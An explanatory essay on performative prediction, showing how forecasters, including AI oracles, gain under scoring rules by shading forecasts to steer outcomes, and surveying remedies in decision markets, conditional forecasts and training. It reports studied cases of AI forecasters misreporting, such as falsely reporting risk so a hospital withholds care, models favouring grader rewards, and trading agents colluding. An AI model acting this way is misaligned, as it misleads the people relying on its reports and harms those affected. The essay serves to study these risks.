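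The exceptions occur only when the stake is zero at the honest forecast, as it is at 50% under the Brier score, or when the response function is flat there. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the probability of either case is zero for a smooth response function drawn at random. Their result covers reports strictly between 0% and 100%.

Their proof that no strictly proper rule avoids the problem in every case starts from a world where every forecast comes true. Every forecast in that world is honest, but a strictly proper rule scores some higher than others, so the forecaster prefers those. They then choose one forecast and change the world very slightly so that only that forecast is honest. If the change is small enough, the forecaster keeps its old preferences and can therefore prefer a dishonest forecast to the honest one.

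The start-up example with a = 0.95 is a case of this. The only honest forecast is 60%, but a forecast of 100% raises the true chance to 98% and cuts the Brier penalty from 0.24 to 0.02.

Chan considers whether fines would deter misreporting. Suppose an auditor fines the forecaster an average of (p − 0.6)² points for reporting p when the honest forecast is 60%. With a = 0.4, the best report falls from 80% to 63.3%. A larger fine of this kind brings it closer to 60% but never all the way, because the fine for a small enough misreport is always less than the gain in score. Chan also points out that the auditor must already have some idea of the right answer.

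### How large the error can be

"Almost never honest" can mean off by very little. If a = 0.01, the start-up's forecaster reports 60.1%. For the Brier score and a yes-or-no event, the general limit that Oesterheld and colleagues prove comes to

|p − f(p)| ≤ L × |p − ½| ≤ L/2

where L is the steepest slope of the response function, up or down. If a forecast can move the true chance by at most a tenth of a point per point, the report is never more than 5 points from the belief. For the logarithmic score the limit is about 0.22L, less than half as large.

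The error can reach these limits when the slope is one half or less. For example, with a slope of a = 0.1 and an honest forecast of 94.4%, a forecaster rewarded by the Brier score reports 100% while believing 95%. At a slope of one half, the error can be as large as 25 points. It shrinks at steeper slopes because the true chance follows the report more closely.

The gap between report and belief is therefore a poor measure of how much the forecaster has influenced the outcome. With a = 0.95, the report differed from the forecaster's belief by only 2 points, but it raised the start-up's chance of success by 38 points.

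Oesterheld and colleagues also bound the distance between the best-scoring report and the honest one. For the Brier score, the distance is at most L/(2 − 2L) if L is below 1, but this bound is too loose to be useful when L is close to 1. In their example, the true chance is 80% for any forecast of 80% or more, and falls by 0.97 points for each point that the forecast drops below 80%. The only honest forecast is 80%. If the forecaster instead reports 0%, which is 80 points away, the true chance becomes 2.4%, so the report is almost accurate and its expected Brier penalty is 0.024 instead of 0.16.

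If the event is a bank run, this forecaster has helped everyone by making it less likely. In the mirror image of the example, the only honest forecast is 20%, but the best-scoring report is 100%, which raises the true chance to 97.6%. The forecaster has the same motive in both cases, and someone who checked only its accuracy would rate it excellent both times.

Readers can't easily correct for the shading. Suppose they learn that the start-up's forecaster says 80% when it believes 68%, so they react to 80% as they once reacted to 68%. The true chance is then only 63.2%, so their correction is also wrong. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes a related problem, that the best-scoring forecast usually isn't stable on reflection, which makes it much less useful for decisions. Someone who read "80%" and then asked the forecaster again would want to hear a different number.

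### Rules designed to shrink the error

For any smooth scoring rule and a yes-or-no event, the condition for the best report is

p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p)/g′(p)

Here g(p) is the forecaster's stake, meaning its score if the event happens minus its score if it doesn't, and g′(p) is how fast the stake grows as the report rises. A high g′(p) also makes small misreports lower the expected score by more. A designer who can't control the response function can still try to make g(p)/g′(p) small everywhere.

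A stake that grows exponentially does this. If g(p) = e^(Kp), the ratio is 1/K for every report. The forecaster receives

- e^(Kp) × (1/K + 1 − p) if the event happens
- e^(Kp) × (1/K − p) if it does not

Oesterheld and colleagues use these exponential scoring rules to prove that a designer can make the error as small as desired when there are two outcomes and the slope of f has a known limit. With K = 40 and a = 0.4, the start-up's forecaster reports 61.7% while believing 60.7%, an error of one percentage point.

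The drawback is that the penalty for a misreport varies enormously with the true chance of the event. With K = 40, the penalty for a misreport of a given size is about 485 million times larger when the true chance is 75% than when it is 25%. If a mistake at 25% cost a human expert one cent, the same mistake at 75% would cost $4.9 million. An AI trained on such a score would have almost no incentive to be accurate about unlikely events, and numbers that vary this much are awkward to compute with.

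No cleverer rule escapes this. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially, even if one looks only at probabilities between, say, 25% and 75%. For a slope of 0.4 and a guaranteed error below a tenth of a point, their formula implies that some misreports in that range cost at least 3.7 million times as much as others of the same size. (The formula gives a loose minimum. For a guarantee of one point it gives no useful figure at all.)

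With three or more outcomes, even impractically high stakes can't guarantee an accurate report. For any given limit on the forecaster's influence, there is some error that no proper scoring rule can rule out. The possible forecasts for three outcomes can be drawn as points on a triangular map, where the height of the ground at each point is the score an honest forecaster would expect there. A forecaster's expected score rises if the true probabilities lie uphill from its report, but barely changes if they lie to one side along the contour. Oesterheld and colleagues construct a response function in which a sideways step in the report pushes the true probabilities uphill. The misreport itself barely lowers the expected score, and the shift in the probabilities more than makes up for it. With only two outcomes, the map is a line, so there is no sideways direction.

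The proof gives a small lower bound on the error. When the forecaster has little influence, the bound is about 0.013 times the limit on that influence, although the smallest achievable error may be larger. The theorem also concerns guarantees that hold for every response function, so a designer who knew more about how readers respond might do better.

### Simulated forecasts with five outcomes

Oesterheld and colleagues used simulations to see how large the error might be in less carefully chosen cases. They simulated forecasts of an event with five possible outcomes, scored with the Brier score. In each run, they randomly drew five sets of probabilities for the event, one for each outcome the forecaster might announce as certain. A less confident forecast led to a weighted average of the five sets. They then calculated the best-scoring forecast and the honest one.

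They generated 1,000 response functions and stopped 52 runs that took more than two minutes, leaving 948.

| | Mean | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the report to the true probabilities | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.076 | 0.138 |
| Distance from the report to the honest forecast | 0.152 | 0.044 | 0.092 | 0.210 |

These are straight-line distances across all five probabilities. Shifting about 7 percentage points from one outcome to another gives a distance of 0.100, and shifting about 11 gives 0.152.

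The size of the error correlated only modestly with the strength of the forecaster's influence (about 0.31). It correlated slightly more with how far the honest forecast was from giving all five outcomes equal chances (0.41). The start-up example suggests why, since a forecaster near 50% has almost no stake in the outcome and so little reason to use its influence. The theoretical limit based on influence alone was much too high here, exceeding the actual error by 0.40 on average.

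The simulations produced substantial errors without a specially constructed case, but they don't measure how common such errors are in practice. Nobody knows whether real audiences respond like these random draws, and most published forecasts probably have very little influence. The simulated responses were also all linear, whereas real depositors may ignore a small risk and panic at a slightly larger one. Oesterheld and colleagues ran separate simulations with two outcomes, but only for slopes between 0 and 1, which excludes self-defeating forecasts.

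The forecaster in these simulations also knows exactly how its readers will respond and uses that knowledge to maximize its score. A real forecaster would have to estimate the response. An AI that matched its forecasts to events without accounting for its own influence wouldn't skew its forecasts in this way. Whether training produces an AI that exploits its influence or one that ignores it is a separate question.

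### Choosing among accurate forecasts

In the bank example, the newspaper's AI could forecast a 10%, 60% or 90% risk of a run, and each forecast would be accurate once published. An AI that maximises its Brier score would choose 100% over any of them, as explained earlier. Even if it couldn't forecast a panic, it would still understate the risk, because the low forecast that scores best is about 3%, and publishing that leaves an 8.2% risk of a run.

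Suppose engineers prevent all shading, so that the AI reports only accurate forecasts but picks whichever of them scores best. The squared gap is then zero, and the penalty equals the uncertainty of the event, which is 0.09 at 10%, 0.24 at 60% and 0.09 at 90%. The AI never chooses 60%, because the outcome is most uncertain after that forecast.

Forecasts of 10% and 90% tie only because they are equally far from 50%. If readers were slightly more excitable, so that the highest fixed point were 95%, its penalty would be 0.0475. The AI would then always print 95%, and the bank would almost certainly have a run.

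Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper rule, a fixed point that lies between others never scores best. For a yes-or-no event, the forecaster therefore prefers either the highest or the lowest fixed point, depending on the rule. The exponential rule described above always gives the forecaster a stake in the event happening, so the newspaper's AI would print a 90% chance of a run. If the newspaper instead applied the rule to the probability of no run, the AI would print a 10% chance of a run.

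A sponsor could also influence the choice by adding a small penalty whenever a run occurs. A similar penalty for rain wouldn't affect a rain forecast, because the forecaster can't change the weather, so the rule would still be strictly proper. For the bank, any extra penalty makes the accurate AI choose 10% over 90%. An AI that is free to shade its report switches from reporting that a run is certain to reporting a number close to zero once the extra penalty exceeds about 0.03 points.

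But this works by giving the AI a stake in the outcome, like the vaccine maker's stake in a bad flu season. For every question, the sponsor has to know which outcome is better, and an AI asked about an election or a lawsuit would be working for one side.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, argues that the real danger is the oracle's freedom to choose among forecasts that would each come true. Trying to remove the oracle's influence is pointless, because people consult it in order to be influenced. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her company is to succeed, and forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true if given. By picking one, the oracle makes a decision about her future on grounds that her question didn't supply. A capable system could learn to use that freedom to pursue its own goals. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026),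 in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose keeping decisions about which answers to release outside the predictor, in separate code with explicit criteria that people can audit.

Heitzig would instead have the oracle report a set of probabilities, chosen by a fixed rule. Readers may act on the whole set, on any part of it, or as if they had received no answer. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that the event could have after any of these responses, and the oracle reports the smallest such set. Heitzig proves that a smallest set always exists, and that it contains only the ordinary single forecast when the answer doesn't affect the event.

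The rule becomes simpler if the answer must be a continuous range and readers never react to a range more strongly than they would to some number within it. If a higher forecast also never makes the event less likely, the range runs from the chance with no forecast to the fixed point that the oracle would reach by repeatedly publishing corrected forecasts. In the bank example, the chance of a run was 30% if the paper printed nothing, and repeated corrections would bring it down to 10%, so the paper would print "10% to 30%". If depositors were already nervous and the chance without a forecast were 70%, it would print "70% to 90%".

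Neither range shows that the opposite outcome is also possible. Heitzig defends this by arguing that readers who start from the chance without a forecast won't reach that outcome, but also offers a wider version that includes every fixed point. In the founder's case, a wide range is itself unsettling and moves the company's chances towards 40%, the figure with no forecast. The smallest set is then a band from 10% to about 26% with some scattered points up to 40%, which would be hard to explain. The wider version is a single range from 10% to 90%, which is easy to explain but gives the founder little information. Heitzig leaves open which version is better, so someone still has to choose, although the designers can do so before they know the question.

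## Forecasts used to choose between actions

People making a decision can ask a forecaster what will happen if they take each possible action. The answer is a conditional forecast, which gives one prediction for each action. For example, climate scientists publish temperature forecasts for several levels of emissions.

Conditional forecasts solve the prophet's dilemma, in which every epidemic forecast was wrong because the government reacted to it. For example, a forecaster can give a 100% chance of many infections without social distancing and a 0% chance with it. The government imposes distancing in response, and infections stay low. The forecast is correct, and would have been even if the government had ignored it.

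### When fixing the action is enough

Boeken and colleagues show that for this to succeed, the forecast must affect the outcome only through the action, and the action and the outcome must have no hidden common cause. Then, once the action is fixed, the chance of each outcome is the same whatever the forecaster says. They also prove that if the forecast can affect the outcome in other ways, there is some pattern of reactions for which no forecast is correct.

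In a real epidemic, a frightening forecast might keep people at home whatever the government does. The forecaster would then have to give a number for each combination of government policy and public behaviour. A bank run is harder still because the depositors' response to the forecast is itself the outcome, so there is no separate action to hold fixed. Boeken and colleagues mention a simpler approach, used by a team forecasting Covid-19 in Germany and Poland. The team looked only a short way ahead, before new measures could have much effect.

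### The forecast that nobody tests

Even when a correct conditional forecast exists, the forecaster may have an incentive not to report it. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example that Othman and Sandholm published in 2010. A listener can take action 0, which succeeds half the time, or action 1, which succeeds a quarter of the time. The listener takes the action with the higher forecast, and the forecaster receives a Brier score only for its forecast of that action.

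| Forecast for action 0 | Forecast for action 1 | Action taken | True chance of success | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 0 | 50% | −0.25 |
| 20% | 25% | 1 | 25% | −0.19 |

The forecaster scores better by understating the chance for action 0. Nobody then takes action 0, so nobody finds out that its forecast was 30 points too low. The forecast for action 1 is exactly right, so a listener who checked the forecaster's record would find no errors, but would succeed half as often as with honest advice.

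As with single forecasts, the forecaster gains by making the outcome easier to predict. With two actions and the Brier score, it gains by misleading the listener whenever the two chances of success add up to less than 100%. For example, if one treatment gives a patient a 40% chance of survival and the other 5%, the forecaster prefers the second because its outcome is easier to predict. If both actions will probably succeed, the better one is also more predictable, so the forecaster has no reason to lie.

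*Joint Scoring Rules* gives an example from intensive care. Patients of a certain type have a 90% chance of dying, which extra care would cut to 20%. The forecaster gets the best expected score by honestly reporting a 90% risk without extra care and falsely reporting a higher risk with it. The hospital then withholds the care, and the forecaster's expected penalty is 0.09 instead of 0.16. Asking for a single forecast doesn't help. If the hospital gives extra care only when that forecast is above 70%, the best-scoring report is exactly 70%, and the patients still don't get the care.

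### Why a better scoring rule isn't enough

Othman and Sandholm proved that the problem extends beyond the Brier score to all symmetric scoring rules, which treat all outcomes alike regardless of which ones the listener wants. If the listener always takes the action that looks best, no symmetric rule makes the forecaster both reveal the best action and report honestly on it. Such a rule gives the same score for predicting certain failure as for predicting certain success, so the forecaster would prefer a certain failure to a doubtful success.

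No payment rule, symmetric or not, can reliably elicit an expert's beliefs about actions the listener will not take. Suppose two experts disagree only about such an action. Any given report then has the same expected payment whichever expert makes it, so no rule can make both of them honest.

In both of these results, the listener takes the forecasts at face value. Boeken and colleagues prove a broader impossibility theorem for listeners who may react in other ways. Suppose a hospital board is choosing between a new treatment that works 95% of the time and an old one that works 50% of the time. The board distrusts any forecast above 90% as sales talk and chooses the old treatment instead. If the forecaster honestly reports 95%, the board chooses the old treatment and the forecaster scores −0.25. If the forecaster reports 90%, the board chooses the new treatment and the forecaster scores −0.05.

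This time the false forecast is for the action that the board takes, so it is scored against the results, but the penalty for being 5 points out is tiny compared with the gain from an easier question. The theorem covers every scoring rule, including the Brier and logarithmic scores, under which a slightly false forecast on an easy question can outscore an honest one on a hard question. It also covers listeners who choose partly at random, so randomness alone does not solve the problem.

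Sometimes the listener can avoid the difficulty by asking about something that no action can change. A farmer deciding whether to cover a crop can pay for a forecast of frost, then check it against a thermometer whether or not she covers the crop. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) applies the same idea to recommendations. If the farmer knows what covering the crop is worth with and without a frost, she can use the night's temperature to score the advice to cover it, even if she didn't follow the advice. A choice between medical treatments has no such check, because no one can observe how the patient would have done with the other treatment.

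### Choosing at random

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) restores the forecaster's incentive to be honest by giving every action some chance of being taken and dividing the forecaster's score by that chance. The paper compares the listener to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If students know which questions the assistant is likely to pick, they neglect the others. But if every question might be picked, and marks for the less likely ones count for proportionately more, each student's expected grade is the same as if the assistant had marked everything.

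Suppose the listener in the first example takes the action with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other action 10% of the time. The score for the less likely action is multiplied by ten. On average, each forecast then counts in full whichever action has the higher forecast, so the forecaster no longer gains by steering the listener. An honest forecaster expects −0.25 for action 0 and −0.19 for action 1, a total of −0.44. Reporting 20% for action 0 lowers the total by 0.09, the square of the 0.3 misreport, to −0.53.

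The drawback is that the listener sometimes knowingly takes the worse action, which here lowers the chance of success from 50% to 47.5%. The listener can reduce this drop by taking the worse action only 1% of the time, but must then multiply the score for that action's forecast by 100. A forecaster who could lose at most 1 point under the ordinary Brier score could then lose 100.

Choosing actions at random does much more harm when lives are at stake. If the intensive care unit withheld extra care from a random 10% of 1,000 patients, about 70 more of them would die. Hospitals do assign treatments at random in clinical trials, but they do it when doctors don't know which treatment is better, and here doctors would already know from the forecast.

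Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a promise to take a bad action at random may not be credible. *Joint Scoring Rules* adds that people may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose, and that training an AI this way takes more data as the probabilities get smaller. But simulated agents can learn from such payments. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) used them to train agents that each held part of the information needed for a repeated choice.

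### Paying the forecaster in results

A company could instead give its adviser a share of the profits and ask what to do. The adviser then gains most when the company does, so the company can follow the advice every time. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) show in *Decision Scoring Rules* that every scheme that rewards an expert for recommending the best action amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the result.

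Selling the shares at rising prices also reveals how good the expert thinks the action is. Suppose the listener in the first example offers 100 shares that each pay $1 if the chosen action succeeds. The first costs 1 cent, the second 2 cents, and so on up to $1. An expert that recommends action 0 buys every share that costs less than 50 cents and expects to make $12.25. If it recommends action 1, it buys only those that cost less than 25 cents and expects to make $3. The expert therefore recommends action 0, and the listener can tell from the number of shares sold that the expert puts the chance of success at about 50%.

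Under the Brier score, a forecaster can be better off if the action fails, whereas an expert who owns shares in the project never is. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that no expert should be allowed to bet against the project, so a market for this kind of advice would have to ban short selling.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a scheme that never rewards bad recommendations, such as paying the expert in shares, can elicit only the best action and its expected value to the decision maker. If an action can only succeed or fail, its expected value reveals the probability of success. With more possible outcomes, the expected value generally doesn't reveal the probability of each. Suppose one treatment brings either full recovery, worth 1, or no improvement, worth 0, with equal chances, and another always brings partial recovery, worth 0.4. The first is better on average, but an expert paid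 only for accuracy would recommend the second, because its result is certain. An expert paid a share of the results would recommend the first and report that it is worth 0.5, but the hospital can't reward the expert for saying whether the treatment's result is uncertain or guaranteed. The expert also has no reason to be accurate about the treatment it didn't recommend.

A principal can sometimes get information from two experts that it couldn't get from one. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, the first expert recommends an action and receives a share of the result, while the second predicts the outcome of that action and receives a Brier score. This works because the principal always follows the first expert's recommendation, so the second can't steer the decision towards an action whose outcome is easier to predict.

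Rewarding a forecaster according to results also requires the decision maker to judge afterwards how well things went, though not to value every possible outcome in advance. *Joint Scoring Rules* objects that an outcome may change the decision maker's values or ability to report them. This is a bigger worry with a capable AI than with a consultant on commission, because the AI might bring about such a change to raise its reward.

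### Adding a small reward for accuracy

Boeken and colleagues show that a decision maker can learn more about the recommended action if it knows that no two actions are close in value. It pays the forecaster the value of the result, plus a proper score that is too small to be worth changing the recommendation for. With values and scores that both run from 0 to 1, the payment is

value of the result + Δ × accuracy score

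where Δ is smaller than the difference in expected value between any two actions.

The two treatments above differ by 0.1, so the hospital could set Δ at 0.08. The forecaster's accuracy score, a Brier score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, would be 0.75 for an honest forecast of the gamble and 1 for the sure thing. Recommending the gamble would then earn the forecaster 0.56 on average, against 0.48 for the sure thing. With Δ at 0.5, recommending the gamble would earn 0.875 and the sure thing 0.90, so the forecaster would recommend the worse treatment.

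This gets round Oesterheld and Conitzer's limit only because the hospital knows something about the gap beforehand. Boeken and colleagues suggest that it might in a choice about a risky operation or a bold marketing campaign. When the actions are close, the reward for accuracy has to be so small that it hardly matters. Even with Δ at 0.08, a forecaster who reports the gamble as 60–40 instead of 50–50 loses just 0.0008. (Competition between forecasters, or a score based on an estimate of the forecast's error, needs no such knowledge.)

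### Judging an adviser by its record

A decision maker might compare advisers over many decisions and keep the better one, rather than design payments. Babichenko (2026) studies this in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, with a government that makes decisions and an opposition that says what it would have done. The public sees only how the government's choices turn out. One side knows everything the other knows and more, and each side cares only about winning the public's test.

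If both sides choose simultaneously, a test that averages a score over many decisions can identify the better informed side. In general, no such test works if one side responds to the other's choice, as an opposition usually does. With only two actions, a test that identifies the better informed side can't also secure more than half of the welfare that the best decisions would bring, and tossing a coin each time would secure half.

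The government does so badly because it is trying to win the test, which isn't the same as choosing well. But Babichenko shows that even if both sides simply recommended what they thought best, the public couldn't tell from the record whether it would have been better off following the opposition. A company that follows one AI's advice while logging a possible replacement's recommendations has the same problem, since it never sees what the replacement's advice would have led to.

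### Decision markets

In 1999 Robin Hanson proposed using markets to compare actions. In a decision market, traders forecast the result of each action in a separate market. The decision maker takes the action whose market has the best price, and trades in the other markets are cancelled. Futarchy is Hanson's proposal to choose government policies this way.

Cancelling trades on the rejected option creates an incentive to lie. Chen and colleagues give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. Market prices imply a 67% chance of profit for solar and 40% for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but knows the chance for solar is 33%. If the trader corrects the solar price, the company chooses wind, the solar trades are void and the trader earns nothing. If the trader also falsely lowers the wind price to zero, the company chooses solar, and the trader expects to earn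 two ninths of a point for correcting the solar price.

The trader steers the company towards the action the market was most wrong about, because that is where the trader can make money. That action needn't be the more predictable one. The company ends up with a 33% chance of a profit instead of 40%, and the trader loses no money on the false wind price.

Choosing the action at random and weighting the scores also removes this incentive, at least for traders who think only about their current trade. If traders' information about one action is also evidence about another, it is an open question whether the market would pool all their information.

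### Correlation and causation

Even if every trader is honest and every price is a correct conditional probability, the prices can lead a decision-maker to choose the wrong action. *Prediction market does not imply causation* (dynomight, 2022) argues that they show what tends to happen when people take an action, which may differ from what the action would cause.

The board of a hypothetical company may replace the chief executive. Replacing her would raise the chance of a profit by 10 percentage points in any circumstances. Half the time, the company has troubles that the board can see but traders can't.

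| | Chance of profit if she stays | Chance of profit if the board replaces her | How often the board replaces her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden troubles | 20% | 30% | 80% |
| No hidden troubles | 70% | 80% | 20% |

When the board replaces the chief executive, the company probably has hidden troubles, so honest traders price the chance of a profit at 40% if she goes and 60% if she stays. Someone who acted on those prices would keep her, although replacing her is better whether or not the company has hidden troubles. The troubles affect both the board's decision and the company's profit, so the second of Boeken and colleagues' conditions fails.

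*Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by a blogger called Anders_H, made this point before dynomight did. It describes a hypothetical market that puts the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States at one in three if Hillary Clinton wins the presidency. Her victory wouldn't cause an attack, but whether Kim Jong-Un still leads North Korea affects both the election and the risk. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* describes decision markets as a form of evidential decision theory, which favours the action that would be the best news rather than the one with the best effects.

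Prices can also mislead a board with no secrets if news may arrive before it decides. Suppose project A has a 60% chance of success. Project B has a 30% chance of passing a laboratory test. If it passes, it will almost certainly succeed, and if it fails the test, the project will fail too. The board will choose B only if it passes. A contract on B's success is void unless the board chooses B, so it is worth nearly $1 today, while the contract on A is worth 60 cents. If the board acted on these prices before the test, it would pick the worse project. The prices are a safe guide only when the board is about to decide and traders know everything it knows.

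dynomight returned to the argument in 2025 in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. Hanson's reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that there is a problem but holds that it has known solutions, one of which is to use prices that are conditional on random decisions. If the board sometimes tosses a coin, and trades count only when it does, hidden troubles no longer affect whether the chief executive goes. Traders would then price a profit at 55% if she goes and 45% if she stays, which is the true effect of replacing her.

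The two sides largely agree on the logic, but call the problem "fundamental" or "minor" depending on how big a drawback they consider the coin tosses. If the board tosses a coin in one case out of a hundred, 99% of the trades are void, and traders need a hundred times the stakes to make their research worthwhile. An organisation with 1,000 decisions to make could open markets on all of them, pick one at random to settle by a coin toss, and settle the other 999 by price. Because only one decision's trades would count, traders could use the same money in every market. That might suit a company choosing among many small projects, but a country deciding whether to go to war has only one decision to make, and its voters are unlikely to accept even a small chance of settling it by a coin toss.

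## Whether trained AI systems learn to shade

An AI forecaster that could gain by shading its reports will do so only if its training leads it to. That depends largely on whether training fits the AI to recorded outcomes or rewards it for outcomes that its reports helped cause.

The start-up described earlier has a 60% chance of raising money if the published forecast is 60%, and that chance changes by 4 points for every 10-point change in the forecast. Suppose developers publish a forecast of 50% for many such start-ups, and 56% of them succeed. The developers fit the model to those results, so it forecasts 56% next. Publishing 56% raises the success rate to 58.4%, which becomes the next forecast. With repeated fitting, the forecasts approach 60%, the honest forecast. If the developers instead try many forecasts and keep the one with the best average Brier score, they will choose the exaggerated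 forecast of 80%.

### Retraining on outcomes

The 2020 paper that brought performative prediction into machine learning, *Performative Prediction*, has names for both end points. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that result from using it, so retraining leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if it has the best score once its own effect on the data is counted. The paper's example is a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. If a forecast of 50% leaves the true chance μ above one half, and each point added to the forecast adds ε points to the true chance, the two forecasts exceed one half by

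- μ/(1 − ε) for the stable model
- μ/(1 − 2ε) for the optimal model

The start-up fits these formulas with μ = 0.06 and ε = 0.4, which gives 60% and 80%.

Juan Perdomo and his coauthors prove that retraining quickly approaches a stable model if the penalty is smooth and curves upwards at some minimum rate, as the Brier penalty does, and the data respond only mildly to changes in the model. Otherwise, retraining may never settle. In the epidemic example, the forecast would swing between 0% and 100%.

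Retraining also removes existing shading. If the start-up's forecaster begins at 80%, successive rounds bring it to 68%, 63.2% and 61.3%. But retraining can still lead to an honest forecast with a bad outcome. A forecaster with no incentive to influence anyone could cause a run on the bank if its first guess happened to be above 60% and retraining raised it to 90%.

The theory assumes that using the same model twice produces the same data, which fails if readers learn to discount the model's forecasts. It also doesn't show that developers should want the stable model. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that stable models can be far from optimal, and give methods for minimising loss that account for the model's influence on the data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the whole field as a search for models that do well on the data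 they produce. A bank that predicts which borrowers will default has good reason to want such a model, because its predictions affect the interest rates it charges, which affect who defaults. Developers who applied the same methods to a public forecaster would train it to report 80%.

### What past questions leave open

One way to avoid rewarding a forecaster for influencing outcomes is to train it only on questions that are already settled, since its forecasts can't change the answers. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) did this with questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. A language model produced several lines of reasoning for each question, using only information from before the outcome, and the training favoured those whose forecasts came closer to what happened.

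That still doesn't determine what the model will do once people read its forecasts. Rubi and Johannes argue that such data leave open which objective an oracle has learned. In the bank example, three objectives lead to very different forecasts.

| What the AI has learned to report | Forecast of a run | Chance of a run once published |
|---|---|---|
| What would happen if it published nothing | 30% | 24.6% |
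| A number that will be accurate once published | 10%, 60% or 90% | The same as the forecast |
| The number with the best expected Brier score | 100% | 94.6% |

For past questions, all three objectives favour the same forecast, so a perfect record on them can't show which one the AI has.

Rubi and Johannes call an oracle consequence-blind if it ignores the effects of its prediction when choosing what to predict, and consequence-aware if it takes them into account. They think an oracle blind to every kind of influence would be the safest, but that training is unlikely to produce one by default, and they know of no way to make it more likely. They are more hopeful about myopia, where the oracle optimizes only its score on the current question and doesn't try to make later ones easier. But myopia wouldn't protect the bank, because a forecast of 100% improves the score on the current question.

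The argument shows that a steering oracle is compatible with its training, but it doesn't show that one is likely. To find the best-scoring report, the AI also has to predict how readers will respond to each number it might publish, and training on past questions never rewards it for doing so. *Joint Scoring Rules* describes how steering could still arise if a model searches through possible predictions and chooses the one with the highest expected score. Developers might build in such a search, or the model might learn to do it. A model that drafts several forecasts and compares them before answering already does part of this search.

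### Selection after release

*Joint Scoring Rules* adds that selection among whole models could favour influence even when the training of each model doesn't. It cites *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), which studied this using simple learners in a game where accepting a smaller reward now raised the reward available on the next turn. The learners were meant to maximise only their immediate reward, so they should always have taken the larger reward now.

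Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and periodically replaces the worst with copies of the best. Some learners began to give up immediate reward. Learners were selected on their total reward over many turns, and the sacrifice raised that total. In a simulated recommendation service, strong selection of this kind also raised scores, partly by changing the users.

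A company does something similar if it publishes forecasts from several versions of a model and keeps the version with the best record. How fast this favours shading depends on how much the forecasts influence outcomes. The start-up's forecaster gains only 0.008 points on average by reporting 80% instead of 60%, and luck affects any one result far more. The company would need about 5,500 start-ups for each version before the expected gap was twice its standard error. If each percentage point of forecast moved the true chance by 0.95 percentage points, reporting 100% would gain 0.22 points, and a handful of start-ups would be enough to favour it. Selection may therefore take years to favour shading when forecasts have slight influence, but favour it quickly when a forecast can nearly ensure that it comes true.

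A forecaster might also learn to pursue high scores for their own sake. Højmark and colleagues (2026) found evidence of something like this outside forecasting, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its own outputs. The run included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing while its users or developers wanted another, and later versions were more likely to do what the grader wanted.

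A forecaster with that tendency would have a reason to choose 100% for the bank, because the outcome determines its score. But the study tested whose wishes a model follows when it has been told that they conflict. A forecaster would have to notice for itself that its report could change the outcome and work out in which direction, and the study did not test that.

### Trading algorithms that hold back

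The evidence about trading is more direct. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, put reinforcement-learning traders into an extended version of Kyle's market. Each period has a new asset, and two AI traders are given its exact value.

The market differs from Kyle's in two ways. First, it includes investors who ignore all information about the asset and buy when the price is below the asset's average value and sell when it is above. Second, the market maker tries to avoid building up a large position of its own as well as to set an accurate price. When there are many uninformed investors, the market maker's effort to limit its position almost completely determines the price.

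Each AI trader uses Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table of the estimated value of each order in each situation. A situation consists of the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price. With 15 possible orders, the table has 46,500 entries. After each trade, the trader moves the relevant entry 1% of the way towards a new estimate, which is the profit from that trade plus 95% of the estimated value of the next situation. It begins by choosing orders at random, then increasingly chooses the order with the highest entry.

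Dou and colleagues ran the market 1,000 times for each set of conditions and continued each run until neither trader had changed its strategy for a million periods. They compared the results with ordinary competition between two insiders and with a cartel in which the two trade as one.

With little noise, the AI traders made about 10% more profit than they would in competition, which was about three quarters of the extra profit a cartel would make. In the table, the AI traders' profit comes from the simulations. The other figures follow from the paper's formulas, assuming the traders' orders are proportional to the gap between the asset's value and its average.

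| | Competition | AI traders | Cartel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average profit for each trader | 49 | 54 | 55 |
| How far the price moves towards the true value | 67% | 58% | 50% |
| Price informativeness, with competition as 100 | 100 | 77 | 56 |

Price informativeness here is the variance of the informed traders' orders divided by the variance of the noise orders. Dou and colleagues report that this ratio falls, mispricing grows, and orders move the price more. In this version of the market, the uninformed investors pay for nearly all of the traders' profits.

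### Punishment and learning bias

To find out why the traders held back, Dou and colleagues forced one of them to order more than usual for a single period. It made extra money at the other's expense. In the next period, both traded aggressively and earned less than usual, then gradually went back to holding back. Holding back is therefore more profitable for a trader, since the extra profit from ordering more lasts one period and is followed by lower profits.

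The traders can't see each other's orders, so they react to prices. When the researchers moved the price with an unexpected noise order equal to 0.25% of a trader's usual order, the traders didn't react. Noise orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all set off roughly the same burst of aggressive trading. When the researchers stopped the traders from taking the previous price into account, the extra profit disappeared.

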